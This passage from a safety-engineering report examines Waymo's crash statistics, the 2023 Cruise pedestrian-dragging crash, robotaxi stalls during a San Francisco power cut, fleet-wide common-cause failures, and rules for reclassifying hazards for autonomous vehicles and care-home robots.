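The human figure for injuries includes a correction for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to the police. Without the correction, the reduction would still be about 74%. The count of serious crashes could rise, because Waymo confirms each one from a police report and marks it "unknown" until it has the report.

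Waymo says it has driven too few miles to test its effect on deaths, and a short calculation supports this. At the national average rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the same distance. At least two people have died in crashes that involved a driverless Waymo car. One was the motorcyclist in September 2025, and the other died in San Francisco in January 2025, when a speeding driver hit a line of stopped cars that included an empty Waymo. A fleet as dangerous as the national average would have two deaths or fewer about 43% of the time. Waymo also cites its simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. These simulations are evidence that the software avoids some human mistakes, but they don't test for new mistakes it might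 make.

Independent researchers agree that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the insurers' research group IIHS, found 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people normally report to the police. IIHS nevertheless considers the federal data too poor to monitor a large expansion continuously. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every company that reports under the order and compares only the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage data. Its results are consistent with Waymo's finding that crashes at intersections and crashes with no other vehicle have fallen most.

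Critics mostly question how widely the comparison applies. Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, adds that there are better ways to prevent fatal crashes even if the technology proves safer. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. Waymo replies that its figures for human drivers come from the same areas and types of road. This makes the comparison fair for those streets but doesn't show how the cars would perform elsewhere.

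Another objection is that the human figures include drunk drivers and old cars. Waymo answers that it wants to measure its effect on traffic as it is. It also cites an insurance study with the reinsurer Swiss Re, in which its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than people driving recent car models. A further objection is that an empty robotaxi has nobody inside to injure. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that airbag deployments have fallen by as much as injuries.

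Its answer about cars that stop unexpectedly is weaker. Waymo says its figures include crashes in which someone runs into a stopped Waymo, but it counts only crashes in which something touches its car, because police data on human drivers are compiled that way. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026), a review of 78 of the company's more serious crashes, describes an SUV that tried to drive round a Waymo on a freeway and hit a pickup truck. The pickup broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet, and two people complained of back pain. By this account nothing touched the Waymo, so the comparison would exclude the crash even though it belongs in the federal reports. A team that wants to know how a slow or stationary car affects other road users has to include such crashes.

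Waymo's data also allow a partial check of one class in the example car's hazard analysis, the S2 for false braking with a car close behind. The class was S2 because the car behind would hit the example car. Of Waymo's 183 injury crashes, 88 were front-to-rear, and at most three of these (3%) involved a serious injury, which looks more like S1. But the data cover crashes at all speeds, and in about 40% of the company's reported crashes between vehicles or with objects, no vehicle's speed changed by even 1 mph. The S2 was for a hard stop at 50 km/h with 10 m between the cars, so the team should keep it until it has data on crashes in that situation.

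### When the action after a crash is the hazard

The robotaxi that Koopman and Widen describe pulling over with a pedestrian trapped underneath belonged to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The crash happened in San Francisco on the evening of 2 October 2023. A human driver knocked the woman into the path of the Cruise car, which hit her at about 30 km/h and then dragged her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h as it pulled over. She survived with serious injuries.

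Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise's lawyers hired, reconstructed what the software had done. The software had misidentified the impact as a collision with the side of the car, and its rule for such collisions was to leave the traffic lane. A side camera showed the woman's legs the whole time, but the software neither classified nor tracked them. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without looking.

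Pulling over is normally a protective action, so a hazard analysis that starts from failures can easily treat "car pulls over after a collision" as the end of the event. But the movement is S3 if someone is under the car. By the threshold rule, if driving over a person is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a lane, the car should not move whenever the probability that someone is underneath is above 0.1%. When the car has hit an object and lost track of it, there is little basis for assuming the probability is below that.

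Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars in November 2023 and changed the software so that they would stay stopped in such cases. It estimated that without the change, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. At an average of 25 miles per hour, that is between 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ and 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, or 25 to 250 times the illustrative target of 10⁻⁸ for a lethal failure. The fleet had driven only about five million miles without a driver. At the estimated rate, it would probably not have had such a crash in that distance, so a clean record up to that evening was very little evidence about this hazard.

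The crash also shows why a record of outcomes needs to separate the machine's actions. If a database lists only one crash and one serious injury, readers cannot tell the harm caused by the impact from the harm caused by the dragging, which was the only part Cruise could have prevented entirely. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA. In 2024 it agreed to pay a $1.5 million civil penalty for the omission and a $500,000 fine in a separate criminal case. California had suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business at the end of 2024.

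For the example car, the team should give each action after a collision its own row in the hazard analysis: staying put, pulling over, unlocking the doors, and letting a remote operator move the car. The car may then pull over only if it has identified what it hit and where that person or object is now.

### When a nuisance grows with numbers

A stopped car protects anyone underneath it, but it also blocks the road. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote employee first. Waymo said afterwards that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But so many cars requested confirmation at once that the answers came late, and cars stood still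 at already congested junctions. The company suspended its service that evening. It later gave the software information about power cuts so that the cars could proceed more decisively.

Each of these stops was a nuisance by itself, and asking for help was a cautious choice. The problem was that the cars shared the same remote employees. Suppose that 800 cars share 20 employees, who need 30 seconds for each request and can therefore answer 2,400 an hour. If each car normally asks once in five hours, there are 160 requests an hour and cars rarely wait. In a power cut, each moving car might ask six times an hour, so the employees can keep only 400 cars moving. The other 400 stand still, each for about ten minutes at a time. These figures are invented, but they show why a test with one car, or even with fifty, would not reveal the problem.

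Where a vehicle stops can also change the severity of the stop. In August 2023, San Francisco's fire department said that two stationary Cruise cars had delayed an ambulance carrying a pedestrian who had been hit by a bus and later died. Cruise denied this and said its video showed that the ambulance had room to pass. The harm in that case remains in dispute, but a delay could kill someone in cardiac arrest, because each minute without resuscitation reduces the chance of survival by roughly 7 to 10 percentage points. If nobody at the scene can help, a two-minute delay is enough to meet the guide value for S3.

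Regulators now treat these events as a safety problem. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) reports that NHTSA wrote to developers on 8 July 2026 about "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with first responders. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. A bill in Congress would require emergency hotlines, geofencing (closing an area to the cars electronically) and enforceable performance standards. NHTSA's administrator has said the agency will use its enforcement powers if the problems continue, according to Land Line's *Feds pave the way for more driverless vehicles* (2026). The agency documented the incidents behind the letter one by one, and the crash order would have captured few of them.

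### A class for the whole fleet

Hazard analysis usually rates one vehicle. For many failures this is good enough, even if all the cars run the same model. If each car has a small chance of missing a pedestrian, the expected number of deaths is the sum of the expected deaths for each car, whether the misses happen separately or together. The sum underestimates the harm when harm grows faster than the number of cars involved.

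Each car in a hypothetical fleet of 800 is stalled for 1% of the time. Either the stalls are independent, or a common cause stops the whole fleet at once for 1% of the time, about three and a half days a year. In the last row, harm is assumed to grow with the square of the number of stalled cars, because each one also blocks the way round the others.

| | Independent stalls | Whole fleet at once |
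|---|---|---|
| Time each car is stalled | 1% | 1% |
| Average number of stalled cars | 8 | 8 |
| Largest number at once | Rarely 20 or more | 800 |
| Average harm, if proportional to the number | 8 | 8 |
| Average harm, if proportional to its square | 72 | 6,400 |

An analyst who looks at a single car sees the same failure in both columns and gives it the same class. The real harm probably lies between the last two rows. Nobody has measured it, but the difference is large enough that the analyst should not ignore it.

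A fleet-level class would need several things that a vehicle-level class does not have:

- A list of what the machines share, such as the model, the map, the mobile network, the remote staff and the latest update.
- An event defined by number, area and time, for instance "more than 20 cars stationary within one square kilometre for over five minutes".
- An estimate of harm to people who have nothing to do with the cars, above all those waiting for an ambulance.
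- An exposure rating that takes account of timing. An earthquake or a power cut stops the cars and increases the need for ambulances at the same moment.
- Protection that does not share the cause. An operator cannot rely on remote staff to clear the streets if the failure is a dead mobile network.

The rating can then lead to requirements that would make no sense for a single car. A company might send each update to 5% of the fleet first, limit the number of cars in one district, or keep enough remote staff to handle a citywide power cut. Releasing updates in stages helps with faults that appear quickly, but not with a weakness that all versions have had from the start.

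In the autumn of 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, recorded about 20 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing a stopped school bus, several of them after a software change meant to prevent it. Waymo's roughly 3,000 cars shared the fault, and the company recalled their software in December. No car hit anyone, so the passes did not count as crashes under the federal order, and the school district's cameras rather than the federal data revealed the pattern. The worst credible outcome, a car hitting a child getting off the bus, is S3.

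### What goes unrecorded with service robots

The federal crash order does not apply to the example robot, since NHTSA limits it to vehicles made mainly for public roads. More general rules apply instead, and most of them require a report only when an injury is serious. American employers must report a worker's death within eight hours, and a hospital admission, amputation or loss of an eye within 24 hours, but this rule does not cover care-home residents. Makers of consumer products in the United States must report defects that could create a substantial hazard, and those in the European Union must report accidents that kill people or seriously damage their health. Both rules may exclude a robot sold only to businesses. The EU's AI Act will add a duty to report serious incidents with high-risk systems, normally within 15 days.

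A bruised shin does not meet these thresholds, and neither does a robot that stops in front of a fire door. If a robot knocks a resident over, the care home will probably record the fall in its own register, perhaps without mentioning the robot. Fuller reporting is possible, as it is for surgical robots. A study of the American database for medical devices found 10,624 reports about them from 2000 to 2013, and about three quarters concerned malfunctions rather than injuries or deaths.

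Missing reports weaken the evidence for a nuisance rating in a way that a team can calculate. If it hears of no injury after *n* events, and would hear of only a share *r* of the injuries, the 95% upper limit on the chance of injury is about

$$\frac{3}{r\,n}$$

With 600 collisions and complete reporting, the limit is 0.5%. If the company learns of only one injury in 20, the limit is 10%, and 600 collisions without a complaint are no better evidence than 30 collisions with someone present to check each person. The team rarely knows *r*, and it is probably lowest where the residents are frailest, because a person with dementia may not be able to say what happened.

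A manufacturer can close part of this gap through its contracts. It can have the robot log every contact and every sudden stop near a person, and ask the care home to compare the log with its falls register each month. The log should take its data from a contact sensor in the bumper rather than from the person detector.

### When nuisance events should change a class

Engineers should agree on the rules for reclassification before the machines go into service, because afterwards the wish to avoid a costly recall could influence their choice of rules. The numbers below are suggestions, and no standard prescribes them.

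1. Review the class at once if a single event causes more harm than the class allows. The reviewers then ask whether the same thing could happen again, not whose fault it was. If the answer could be yes and the harm is lethal, the company restricts the function in every machine that shares it until the review is finished.

2. For each harmless event, change one ordinary condition and rate it again. If a car stopped for nobody on an empty street, the reviewers imagine a motorcyclist behind it. If a bus was standing empty when the car passed, they imagine a child getting off. When the new version is credible and more severe, it gets its own row.

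3. Set a limit on how often each nuisance may occur. If the team expects ten needless stops near people in a month, chance alone would produce 19 or more in fewer than one month in a hundred, so 19 should start a review. A higher rate does not by itself make an event more severe, but it usually means that the machines are meeting a situation the analysis left out.

4. Look for a common cause when several machines fail together. In the fleet of 800 cars with independent stalls, 20 or more would be stationary at once less than 0.1% of the time. If it happens, the team should stop treating the stalls as separate events and rate them as one.

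5. Treat any delay to an emergency service as a safety event from the first occurrence, whether or not anyone can prove harm. The patient's outcome is often confidential, and waiting for proof would leave the class unchanged for years.

6. Review the class before a change of place, users or software, such as a robot's move from an office to a care home, without waiting for an incident.

7. Make it harder to lower a class than to raise it. The team needs enough events from the same situation, reporting that it has checked for gaps, and approval from someone who does not have to pay for the higher class. If the only argument is that nothing has happened yet, the class stays.
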